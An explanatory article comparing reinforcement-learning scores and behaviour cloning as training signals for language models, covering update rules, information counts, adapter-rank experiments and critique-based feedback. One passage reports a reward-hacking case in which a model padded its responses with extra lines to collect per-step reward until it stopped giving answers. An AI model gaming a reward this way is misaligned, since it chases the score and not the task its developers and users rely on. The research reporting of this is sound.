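# Scoring outputs or copying behaviour: evaluation and imitation compared as training signals

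## Scoring outputs and copying behaviour: what is being compared

Machine-learning systems that take actions or write text learn mainly from two kinds of training signal. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output, a person or program grades it, and training makes well-graded outputs more likely. In imitation learning, the system receives records of what a teacher did, and training makes it more likely to do the same. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually learn from both. They first copy an enormous amount of human text, then a smaller set of chosen answers, and afterwards practise on tasks where a person or program grades their attempts. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) describe imitation followed by reinforcement learning as the standard order for the later stages of training in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*.

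Imitation is more common in machine learning than the term suggests. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and that translation systems copy translators. He counted reinforcement learning and game-playing programs among the exceptions. On a given problem, the choice between copying people and scoring outputs affects how capable a system becomes for a given amount of human effort. It also matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, because a system trained to copy people and one trained to get high scores can go wrong in different ways.

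### A question with four right answers

Suppose someone asks a language model for a prime number between 10 and 20. The correct answers are 11, 13, 17 and 19. The model's *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the question into a probability for each possible answer. Say the policy assigns a probability of 0.20 to 11, 0.10 to 13, 0.05 each to 17 and 19, and the remaining 0.60 to 15, which is wrong. The model's *pass rate*, the probability that it succeeds in one attempt, is therefore 0.40.

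An *action* is one choice by the policy. A one-word answer involves a single action, and a long answer involves one for every token (a word or piece of a word). An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the question to the end of the answer. A *score*, or reward, is a number that grades one output. In this example it is 1 for a prime in the range and 0 for anything else. An *evaluator* is anything that can score any output it is given. For primes, it can be a few lines of code. For an essay, it might be a person or a *reward model*, a network trained to predict people's judgements. A *demonstration* is a full record of what a teacher did in the same situation, which here is just the answer "17".

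Reinforcement learning pioneers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call a score evaluative feedback and a demonstration instructive feedback. Evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action the learner took, while instructive feedback gives the right action whatever the learner did. If the model answers 15 and receives a 0, the 0 applies only to 15. If the model had answered 13, it would have received a 1, and its designers would have learned nothing about 15. The demonstration "17" is the same in both cases.

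Barto explains that a learner with only evaluative feedback must therefore explore by trying alternatives and comparing their evaluations. Even a good score doesn't generally show whether some untried action would have done better. A pass-fail score is a partial exception, since no action can score better than a pass. The demonstration shows that 17 is an acceptable answer, assuming a competent teacher, but not whether 11 is also acceptable or whether 15 is unacceptable.

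### The two update rules

Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for an answer, $y^*$ for the teacher's answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to $y$. *Behaviour cloning*, which people who work on language models call supervised fine-tuning, minimises this loss over a set $D$ of demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{clone}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big]$$

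The loss is small when the policy gives the teacher's answers high probability. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected score of the learner's own answers, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. Its basic method is the *policy gradient*. The two methods then move the parameters in these directions:

$$\text{cloning:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\,1\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\,\big]$$

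$$\text{policy gradient:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. The baseline $b(x)$ is usually the average score on question $x$. Subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

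The policy gradient and cloning formulas have the same form. If the score is 1, the baseline is 0, and the outputs come from the teacher instead of the learner, the policy gradient becomes cloning. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) present cloning this way in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, and Lv and colleagues list it in a table of reinforcement-learning methods as the one whose advantage (the score minus the baseline) always equals 1.

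The methods share a form but differ considerably, as the prime-number question shows. The table below gives the push that each method applies to each answer's logit, the raw number that the network converts into a probability. Treating the five answers as separate options is a simplification, because a real network's parameters affect many answers at once.

| Answer | Probability now | Cloning the demonstration "17" | Policy gradient, on average |
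|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| 13 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| 17 | 0.05 | +0.95 | +0.03 |
| 19 | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| 15 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.24 |

Cloning sharply raises the probability of 17 and lowers every other answer's in proportion to its current value. It has no term for bad answers, and the others fall only because probabilities must sum to one, so the correct answer 11 falls along with the incorrect 15. If many teachers had answered and had chosen the four primes equally often, cloning would on average have pushed all four up, since it pulls the policy towards the teachers' mixture of answers.

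The policy gradient raises the probability of all four primes and lowers that of 15, but the increase is larger for primes that the model already produces. The answer 17 gains little because the model seldom produces it. Wen and colleagues split the update into a part from successes and a part from failures. In this example, the 40% of attempts that succeed receive a weight of +0.6, and the 60% that fail receive a weight of −0.4. Cloning drops the part from failures, but it avoids what Wen and colleagues call gradient starvation. As the pass rate approaches zero, a learner that must find its own successes has almost nothing to reinforce, while a demonstration supplies a success regardless of the pass rate.

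Cloning can also be written as though the learner had produced the outputs itself. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with importance sampling, a standard way to correct an average when the samples come from a different distribution. The score becomes 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 for anything else, and each match is weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. *GFT* (2026) contains the same kind of derivation. For the prime-number question, the model would say 17 once in twenty attempts, and that answer would count twenty times. The other three primes would score 0. With a long answer, an exact match might never occur in any feasible number of attempts, so rewriting the formula this way doesn't provide a practical way to get the demonstration's benefit without a teacher.

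Wu and colleagues attribute cloning's poor performance on new problems to the $1/\pi_\theta$ weight, which they cancel by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of a small model (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary cloning and 31.6% after the reweighted version. Both versions used demonstrations and no scores. Weighting alone can therefore produce a gap of 13.6 points, which is a reason to be careful about crediting the scores when an experiment finds that reinforcement learning outperforms cloning.

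The analogy with reinforcement learning also doesn't settle which weighting is right. Wen and colleagues start from nearly the same equations and multiply the cloning loss by one minus the pass rate, which they estimate from two attempts by the model. Their rule gives the most weight to questions the model fails, while Wu and colleagues' rule gives the least weight to teacher tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and these will often occur in the same questions. Both papers report gains over plain cloning, in different models and with different data.

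Lv and colleagues go further and argue that the two methods optimise a single objective, "without intrinsic conflict". Their objective is the expected score minus a penalty for diverging from the teacher's distribution, and its gradient is a policy-gradient term plus a cloning term. This seems right about where training ends, at least when the teacher is always correct, since a policy that always answers 17 is optimal under both methods. It is less clearly right about how training gets there, since in the table the two methods push 11, 13 and 19 in opposite directions. And any two objectives can be added together, so being able to add these two does not show that a score and a demonstration contain the same information.

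### Three differences that the usual names run together

"Evaluation" and "imitation" sound like a single contrast, but ordinary reinforcement learning and ordinary cloning differ in at least three respects.

One is the content of the signal, which can be a number that grades an output or an action to take. Another is the source of the outputs. Training is *on-policy* when the learner has just produced the outputs itself, and off-policy when they come from a teacher or from an older policy. There is also the frequency of the signal. A demonstration contains a target for every token, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

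$$\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

A score for the finished answer arrives once per episode, however long the answer is, and the learning algorithm then has to determine which of the many actions deserve credit. Barto notes that this would be simple if every action came with its own evaluation, but that delayed effects complicate it.

These differences can vary independently. *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells training tools, illustrates some of the combinations with chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end of each game. Cloning is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. A chess engine that grades each of the novice's moves scores the learner's own outputs at every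 step. The analogy can be extended to other combinations. A coach who names the best move in positions that the novice has reached provides actions in the learner's own situations, and an engine that grades the grandmaster's games scores someone else's outputs.

An experiment that compares standard supervised fine-tuning with standard reinforcement learning changes several factors at once, so a difference in results alone cannot show which change caused it. A few studies have separated these factors. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares on-policy and offline training, each with and without negative examples. It finds that models trained with reinforcement learning drift less from their starting point, and attributes this to on-policy data, with negative examples making little difference. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) classifies methods by the source of the training data, the source of the reward, and how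 the algorithm converts the reward into a weight on each output.

### Where the mixed methods fall

Much of the training of current language models fits neither pure type.

| Method | Content of the signal | Source of the outputs | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | An action (the next token) | Human writers | Every token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | An action | A teacher | Every token |
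| Policy gradient with a final score | A score | The learner | Once per episode |
| Preference learning | A comparison of two outputs | Usually the learner or an earlier version of it | Once per pair |
| Cloning one's own filtered successes | A pass or fail, converted into a demonstration | The learner or an earlier version of it | One verdict per episode, then a target for every token |
| Distillation on a teacher model's text | An action, or the teacher's probabilities for all actions | The teacher model | Every token |
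| On-policy distillation | A score computed from the teacher's probabilities | The learner | Every token |

In preference learning, an annotator or a model picks the better of two answers. Developers can fit a reward model to many such choices and then use it as the evaluator in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the separate reward model. The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) describes DPO as treating the policy itself as the reward model and raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods use an evaluative signal, since choosing between two answers ranks them but does not supply a better third.

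Cloning a model's own filtered successes is the clearest case of a misleading label, because the loss comes from imitation but the training signal comes from evaluation. The model attempts a question many times without a teacher, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary cloning loss. Half of the surviving answers to the prime-number question would be 11, a quarter 13, and an eighth each 17 and 19. Cloning that mixture pushes 11 by +0.30 and 15 by −0.60. These updates are 2.5 times the values in the policy-gradient column of the table above, as are those for the other three answers. In general, the average update on a question equals the policy gradient divided by the pass rate. The match is exact only if the model draws fresh attempts after every update. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares training on data ranging from a single sample from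 the initial model to new data generated by the model at every step, and finds that fresher data reduce forgetting of old skills.

On-policy distillation is the reverse case. The learner writes an answer, and a stronger model scores each token by how much more probable that token is under the teacher than under the learner:

$$r_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

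Thinking Machines Lab feeds these numbers into ordinary reinforcement-learning code, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families whose developers have adopted the technique. The signal has the form of a score, but it measures agreement with the teacher, and all the information in it comes from the teacher's behaviour. Suppose the correct answer is 11, but the teacher nearly always answers 17 and gives 11 a probability of only 0.01. The learner's correct answer then receives log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0.

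### One score is not an evaluator

Arguments about the two signals often compare unequal amounts of information. A single score rates one output, while an evaluator can score any output, as many times as needed. A learner that gets a 0 for answering 15 has ruled out one candidate. With access to the evaluator, it can submit every whole number from 11 to 19 and find all the correct answers.

A single demonstration differs from a teacher who will demonstrate on request, just as a single score differs from an evaluator. Repeated requests reveal more about what the teacher does, but they may not reveal every correct answer. For example, a teacher who favours 17 may never mention 11, even if 11 is also correct. The natural comparisons are therefore between one score and one demonstration, and between an evaluator and a teacher. Showing that an evaluator beats one demonstration, or that a teacher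 beats one score, proves little.

Evaluators differ in quality, too. *DeepSeekMath* distinguishes between rewards computed by a rule and rewards computed by a model. A rule such as a primality check is correct by construction, whereas a reward model is only as good as the judgements it learned from, and its scores on unusual outputs are unreliable.

### Information, generality and three claims

A signal's information content is how much it reduces uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A number of bits means little unless we know what the uncertainty is about and what unit the bits are counted over. A page-long demonstration contains a lot of information about the teacher's wording but perhaps little about why the answer is correct. Which signal provides more information can also depend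 on whether we count per token, per episode or per hour of a person's work.

The generality of a signal is the range of problems on which someone can supply it without excessive effort or expense and the learner can improve by it. It differs from generalisation, which is how well a trained policy does on new inputs. Many unsolved mathematical problems have a perfect evaluator, but a learner with a pass rate of zero gets no useful differences in score from it. Wu and colleagues point out that some datasets contain only good examples, with no failures and no reward model, so cloning is the only one of the two signals available.

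With these definitions, the case for evaluation over imitation divides into claims that people often make in one breath.

The quantity claim is that evaluation carries more information than imitation. This seems surprising because a pass-fail score carries at most one bit, while a demonstration can run to thousands of tokens. Defenders of the claim therefore need to specify which information they are counting, or to mean an evaluator rather than a score.

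The structure claim is that evaluation carries a different and richer kind of information than demonstration, regardless of the amount. Scores for 11 and 15 distinguish a good answer from a bad one, which no number of demonstrations of 17 would do directly. But this difference alone doesn't show that evaluation is richer, because a demonstration contains a working answer, which a low score lacks.

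The more modest reach claim is that evaluation may be no richer than imitation but applies to more problems, chiefly those where people can recognise a good output without being able to produce one. This could be true even if the quantity and structure claims were both false. If no teacher can solve a problem, there are no demonstrations to imitate, so even one bit per attempt from evaluation is a better signal.

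## How many bits a score and a demonstration deliver

A pass-fail score usually carries less than its maximum of one bit, and a demonstration can carry many bits or almost none. Both amounts depend on how likely the learner already was to give the right answer, and they are easy to calculate for a one-token answer.

### A one-token answer

Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, the answer is a single token, and the learner gives it probability $p$, which is therefore also the pass rate. Information theory measures the information in an event by how surprising it is: an event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a one-in-eight event carries 3. A demonstration shows the learner the right token, so it delivers

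$$I_{\text{demo}}=\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

With a score, the learner answers and finds out whether it passed. A pass has probability $p$ and a failure has probability $1-p$, so the average information is

$$I_{\text{score}}=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

| Pass rate | Demonstration (bits) | Pass-fail score (bits, on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
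| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

An untrained model picking at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a pass rate of about 1/100,000. At that rate, the demonstration delivers about 92,000 times as many bits as the score, because the learner was almost certain to fail and so learns almost nothing from failing. The two deliver the same number of bits at a pass rate of 0.5. Subtracting the demonstration's formula from the score's leaves $(1-p)\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half, so the score delivers more above that rate. At 0.9 it delivers about three times as many bits.

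The crossover at one half gives no general reason to expect scores to deliver more bits than demonstrations to strong learners. The score formula averages over passes and failures, while the demonstration formula covers only the case in which the learner's favourite answer is right. A well-calibrated learner that is 90% sure of an answer is wrong one time in ten, and a demonstration then delivers many more bits. Suppose the learner spreads its remaining 10% evenly over ten other answers. Averaged over all the possibilities, a demonstration delivers 0.80 bits, while a score for the favourite answer delivers 0.47. In general, a demonstration of the only right answer delivers at least as many bits on average as a score for one guess, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out the score.

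A learner that can consult an evaluator repeatedly will eventually get all the information the demonstration gave, but slowly. If it has no idea which of 100,000 tokens is right, it needs about 50,000 guesses on average, because a pass-fail evaluator takes only one candidate at a time and most candidates are very likely to fail. If the learner could instead ask whether the right token is in a given half of the vocabulary, 17 questions would be enough.

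### Why the pass rate belongs on a logarithmic scale

The score delivers more bits than a demonstration when the pass rate is above one half. That region covers half of an evenly spaced axis from 0 to 1, but training doesn't move along such an axis evenly. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computation used to train it, are power laws. If the pass rate follows one too, going from 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 takes about as much computation as going from 1/10,000 to 1/1,000, so a graph that gives equal width to equal computation needs a logarithmic axis. On a logarithmic axis from 1/100,000 to 1, the region above one half takes up 6% of the width, and the score delivers more than a tenth of a bit only once the pass rate exceeds about 1.3%.

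A logarithmic plot of the pass rate compresses the top of the range, so an improvement from 90% to 99.9% reliability is barely visible, even though it can take substantial resources and matters a great deal to users. The plot is therefore a poor guide to how a competent learner becomes dependable, though it shows well how a weak learner gets started.

Low pass rates also make the updates erratic. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of containing a success. Nearly every batch gives the learner nothing to reinforce, and then a rare success produces one large update. This is a good reason to imitate first and score later, because copying text raises the pass rate enough for scores to be informative. Developers can also keep the pass rate near one half by choosing questions of suitable difficulty. Self-play, in which a game-playing program competes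 against a copy of itself, does this automatically, because an equal opponent wins about half the games.

### From one token to thousands

For a longer answer, the information in a demonstration is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, while a score for the whole episode still carries at most one bit. John Schulman and his colleagues argued in *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) that supervised learning provides O(tokens) bits, a number proportional to the number of tokens, while policy gradients provide O(1) bits, regardless of the episode's length. Language-model datasets typically have a loss of around 1 bit per token, so a demonstration thousands of tokens long can contain thousands of bits.

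One natural objection is that a policy-gradient update changes billions of parameters and so must contain far more than one bit. Thinking Machines answered it with a short proof. Write the update from one episode $\tau$ as $G=S\cdot\text{Adv}$, where $S=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ and the advantage, Adv, is the score minus the baseline. Let $R$ be the reward function, which the learner doesn't know. Given the current policy and the training history, $S$ is independent of $R$, because the learner computes it from its own output. Only the advantage depends on $R$. Processing a message can't add information to it, so

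$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(\text{Adv})$$

Here $I$ is the information that the update carries about the reward function, and $H$ is the average surprise in the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ distinct values, the update carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits of this information, however large the network is. The update contains many numbers, but the score determines only the size and sign of the step along a direction the learner had already computed.

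Whole training runs therefore deliver few bits. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits if every attempt yields one. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts and so at most 5.3 million bits.

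One bit per attempt is too high a limit when several attempts address the same question. Suppose the question has one right final answer and the 32 attempts all end differently. At most one can be right, so there are only 33 possible patterns of scores, and the 32 scores together carry at most $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits. For 10,000 such problems the limit is roughly 50,000 bits, and it is lower still if some attempts give the same answer.

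### Do small adapters confirm the count?

Thinking Machines compared these totals with the storage capacity of a small set of trainable parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each one the product of two thinner matrices. The *rank* is the width of those thin matrices and determines how many parameters training can change. At rank 1, the smallest setting, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research that Thinking Machines cited found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, almost 20 times the 320,000 bits in the mathematics experiment. If the count is right, rank 1 should be enough for reinforcement learning, while supervised learning on a large dataset should exceed a small adapter's capacity.

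The experiments matched this expectation. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B by policy gradient on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, trying a range of learning rates for each adapter size. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the parameters, to within the noise of reinforcement learning. The team avoided Qwen models here because their pretraining data had improved their mathematics, which would have made it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added. A larger run on harder problems did use a Qwen model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and again the learning curves were nearly identical for adapters of different sizes and for full training. In supervised fine-tuning on two instruction and reasoning datasets, by contrast, the low-rank adapters kept pace with full training at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank.

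This supports the bit count, but a small adapter might also suffice because the change that training makes is simple, however much information the signal carries. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), which covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards such as checked mathematical answers, notes that even when every parameter is free to change, the updates fall within small parts of the network. That finding is equally consistent with a signal that carries too little information and with a pretrained model that needs only a slight adjustment.

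A better test would vary the number of bits and check whether the required rank changes. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Gernitis, describes such a test on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Gernitis trained the model on MATH problems with one of three rewards at a time: a correctness score at the end, a score for each reasoning step, or a score for each token from a larger model. Each reward was paired with five adapter ranks and with full training, and each combination ran three times, for 54 runs in total. Rank 1 was enough under all three rewards. It reached 55.0% accuracy with the final score, against 55.3% for full training, and 42.7% with per-token scores, against 42.0% for full training.

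Gernitis concluded that this falsifies the link between bits and adapter capacity, which seems too strong. Each run had 100 steps of 16 episodes, with at most 1,536 tokens per episode, so it produced at most about 2.5 million tokens. Even at one bit per token, that may not exceed the capacity of a rank-1 adapter. The evaluation also used only 100 problems, too few to detect a difference of a few points. The result does undermine the reverse inference, that a tiny adapter's success implies a signal of one bit per episode, because the adapter did equally well with a much denser signal.

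The densest signal also produced the least improvement. The model started at 37.5% and averaged about 52% with one correctness score per episode and 43% with a score on every token. According to Gernitis, the per-token reward helped less because it measured resemblance to the larger model rather than correctness.

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, trained with reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems, reached 79.3% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128. A bit count could not have predicted this collapse, because spare capacity should be harmless if only capacity mattered. The paper attributes it to unstable optimisation that depends on the rank and the batch size together. The sweep used a single random seed, and Thinking Machines saw no such collapse in their own runs, so the exact threshold may not mean much. But rank evidently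 affects stability as well as storage, which makes adapter experiments a rough way to measure bits.

### The loss per unit of computation

Counting bits per episode understates the gap in training efficiency, because the learner must generate the whole episode before it gets a score. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimated that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining.

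For pretraining, he starts from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, which gives a ceiling of about 16 bits per token. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and a model well into pretraining predicts text well enough to leave only about 3. For reinforcement learning, he assumes a pass-fail score and a pass rate near 50%, where the score is most informative. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, so he takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length for reasoning models of that period. This gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million output tokens per episode, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

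These inputs give ratios of 30,000 and 3 million, so the bottom of his range must come from the shorter episodes earlier in training. The figure of 3 bits per token is also less certain than the episode lengths. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which he takes to have about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ training tokens. He counts about 30 bits per parameter, which comes to 3 bits of storage per token. But 30 bits is the memory each parameter occupies, not the amount of information it has learned. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cited, the model could retain only about 0.2 bits per token. The ratios would then be roughly 2,000 and 200,000, still very large.

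Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits. A signal with a higher limit need not teach more, because it may carry less information than the limit allows and the learner may not absorb all of it. He adds that a signal with few bits can still carry the relevant information, since success at a task nearly always matters to the task and the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom does. His best guess is that the shortage of bits leads reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the areas developers train on, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that larger pretraining runs used to bring. The bit count alone can't establish this, because the calculation doesn't distinguish broad information from narrow.

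A constant-factor loss of information per unit of computation doesn't imply that reinforcement learning must yield smaller gains for every further tenfold increase in computation, though people sometimes infer this. Suppose performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, and reinforcement learning extracts 10,000 times less information from each unit. The line then moves four powers of ten to the right, but its slope stays the same. Reaching a given level of performance takes 10,000 times as much computation, but each further tenfold increase improves performance as much as it would without the loss.

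The line flattens only if the loss grows as training proceeds. Longer episodes would make the loss grow, and Thinking Machines did see reasoning lengthen during their runs. Suppose episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far. The total number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of episodes, so 100 times the computation yields only 10 times as many scores. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of scores, the slope against computation is half what it would be if episode length stayed constant. A pass rate approaching 100% would also reduce the information per score, unless developers supply harder questions. Both effects are moderate, and developers can limit the first by controlling episode length.

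### Scores that carry more than one bit

An episode delivers at most one bit if the only feedback is a pass-fail verdict at the end, but designers can choose feedback that carries more. If a program must pass ten tests, reporting how many it passed can carry up to $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits, and reporting the result of each test can carry up to 10. A judge who ranks eight answers from best to worst chooses among 40,320 possible orders, which can carry up to 15.3 bits, or nearly 2 bits per answer. A reward stored as a 32-bit number can carry up to 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few of them.

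Scoring each step helps most when whole episodes rarely succeed. If a learner gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a final pass-fail score delivers about 0.011 bits. Separate verdicts on all ten steps deliver 10 bits. Even if the checker stops at the first mistake, the learner receives about two verdicts on average, or about 2 bits.

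*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that policy gradients with per-step rewards can raise accuracy on the first few tokens of the correct answer if the starting policy already gives those tokens a non-trivial probability. The learner still needs a realistic chance of producing the opening, though not the complete answer, so per-step rewards ease the problem of low pass rates without removing it.

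The theorem assumes accurate step scores, which are hard to obtain. In Gernitis's experiment, a learned model judged how plausible each reasoning step looked, without seeing the correct answer. Accuracy rose to between 46% and 51% within the first 40 training steps, then fell to zero by step 80, both at every adapter rank and in full training. The training code added up the rewards from all remaining reasoning steps and counted each new line as a step, so the model could collect more reward by writing more lines. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and it stopped giving a final answer. The updates had spiked to about nine times their healthy size well before the responses reached that limit. Gernitis blames the way the rewards accumulated rather than their density, and the stable runs with per-token rewards support that reading.

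### Error messages and written critiques

Many episodes also contain information that the score leaves out. When a program crashes, the error message may give the line, the type of error and the input that caused it, but an ordinary policy gradient uses only the score of zero. Thinking Machines accordingly limited their claim to policy-gradient methods. Model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner also trains to predict what its environment will do next, could extract much more from the same episode.

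*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use such messages without a stronger teacher. The model writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then reads the feedback and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. Training makes a token more likely if the feedback raised its probability and less likely if the feedback lowered it, so one message produces a separate adjustment for every token. On a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same question. The new method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

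They also tried the method where the environment returned only scores, using a successful attempt at a question as feedback for the failed ones. Average accuracy across science and tool-use tasks was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO was ahead in biology after five hours of training for both models tested. The environment supplied no extra bits, so the gain came from the model's ability to compare a right answer with a wrong one and find where they diverged. The one-bit ceiling was therefore not what held GRPO back on these tasks, and at least part of the signal's apparent weakness comes from using it poorly.

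Written critiques are a still more flexible form of feedback. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a score of 0.8. Their method keeps the words. A model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the model then trains to reproduce the answer when it sees the question with the comment placed in front of it. It thereby learns which sorts of answer attract which sorts of comment. In symbols, the trained policy approximates

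$$\pi(o\mid x,c)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,o)$$

where $x$ is the question, $o$ the answer, $c$ the comment and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. To get a good answer, the user puts a favourable comment in front of the question. In a second stage, the model generates answers under favourable comments, receives new comments on them and trains again.

The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 27.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. The first stage raised this to 28.8%, slightly less than the 30.4% from cloning the model's own correct answers, and the second stage raised it to 38.7%. GRPO reached 38.4% using numerical scores from the same critic, the small commercial model GPT-5-nano. Their best figures on general reasoning were 47.8% and 47.5%. Critiques therefore did about as well as scores, which is notable because the method uses only the cloning loss, but the extra information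 in critiques brought no measurable gain in accuracy.

The model had nevertheless learned information that a score would have left out. On one mathematics benchmark it scored 68.5% when given a fully favourable comment and 17.1% when given a fully unfavourable one. When the comment mentioned code, 74% of its answers contained code, compared with 23% under the favourable comment. Much of what it learned from the critiques was evidently about style. The quality of the comments also mattered, and accuracy was 2.5 points lower with comments written like a casual user's than with comments written like a professional reviewer's. Praise for being concise led the model to write shorter answers, which received more praise, until training became unstable. The experiment did use some scores, although its title suggests otherwise. In the first stage, Luo and colleagues used correctness to select one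 right and one wrong answer per question, and they picked out favourable comments by their numerical scores.

A separate difficulty is that a model trained with critiques must later do well without them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe critiques as richer than scores and cheaper than demonstrations. They found that rewarding a model for revising its work after criticism improved the revisions but hardly improved its first attempts. One remedy trains the model to produce the revised answer on its first attempt, and another trains it to predict the critique. Both outperformed standard GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

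The first remedy depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the average score of the revisions, the model learns nothing from a group in which every revision succeeds, however informative the critique was. With eight revisions that each succeed 95% of the time, this happens in about two thirds of groups, even though the first attempts may still be poor. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of the first attempts instead.

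Critiques can also include demonstrations. If a model gives 15 as a prime between 10 and 20, the comment "15 is divisible by 3" evaluates the answer and gives a reason that also excludes 12 and 18, while "17 would have been right" is a demonstration. A critic who is free to write either can deliver as many bits as a teacher, so a gain from critiques shows the value of evaluation alone only if the critic never supplies the answer.

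## How much of that information concerns the task

The bit counts so far count all bits equally, but a learner benefits only from those that help it succeed at the task. A teacher's written solution to a mathematics problem contains the reasoning that leads to the answer, along with the teacher's vocabulary, layout, habits and accidents. The text doesn't mark which parts are the reasoning, and cloning trains the policy to reproduce all of it.

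### Splitting a demonstration's bits

The pass rate gives a rough measure of the relevant part. If a learner succeeds with probability $p$, the probability it gives to a correct demonstration is $p$ times the share of that particular answer among its correct ones. Taking logarithms splits the demonstration's information into two terms:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)}=\log_2\frac{1}{p}+\log_2\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,\text{ correct})}$$

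The term $\log_2(1/p)$ is the *task-relevant information*. It equals the smallest change to the policy, in bits, that would make it always answer this question correctly. The other term only identifies which correct answer the teacher gave. In the prime-number example, the learner gave "17" a probability of 0.05 and had a pass rate of 0.40. The demonstration therefore carried 4.3 bits, of which 1.3 were about giving a correct answer and 3.0 were about choosing 17 over the other primes.

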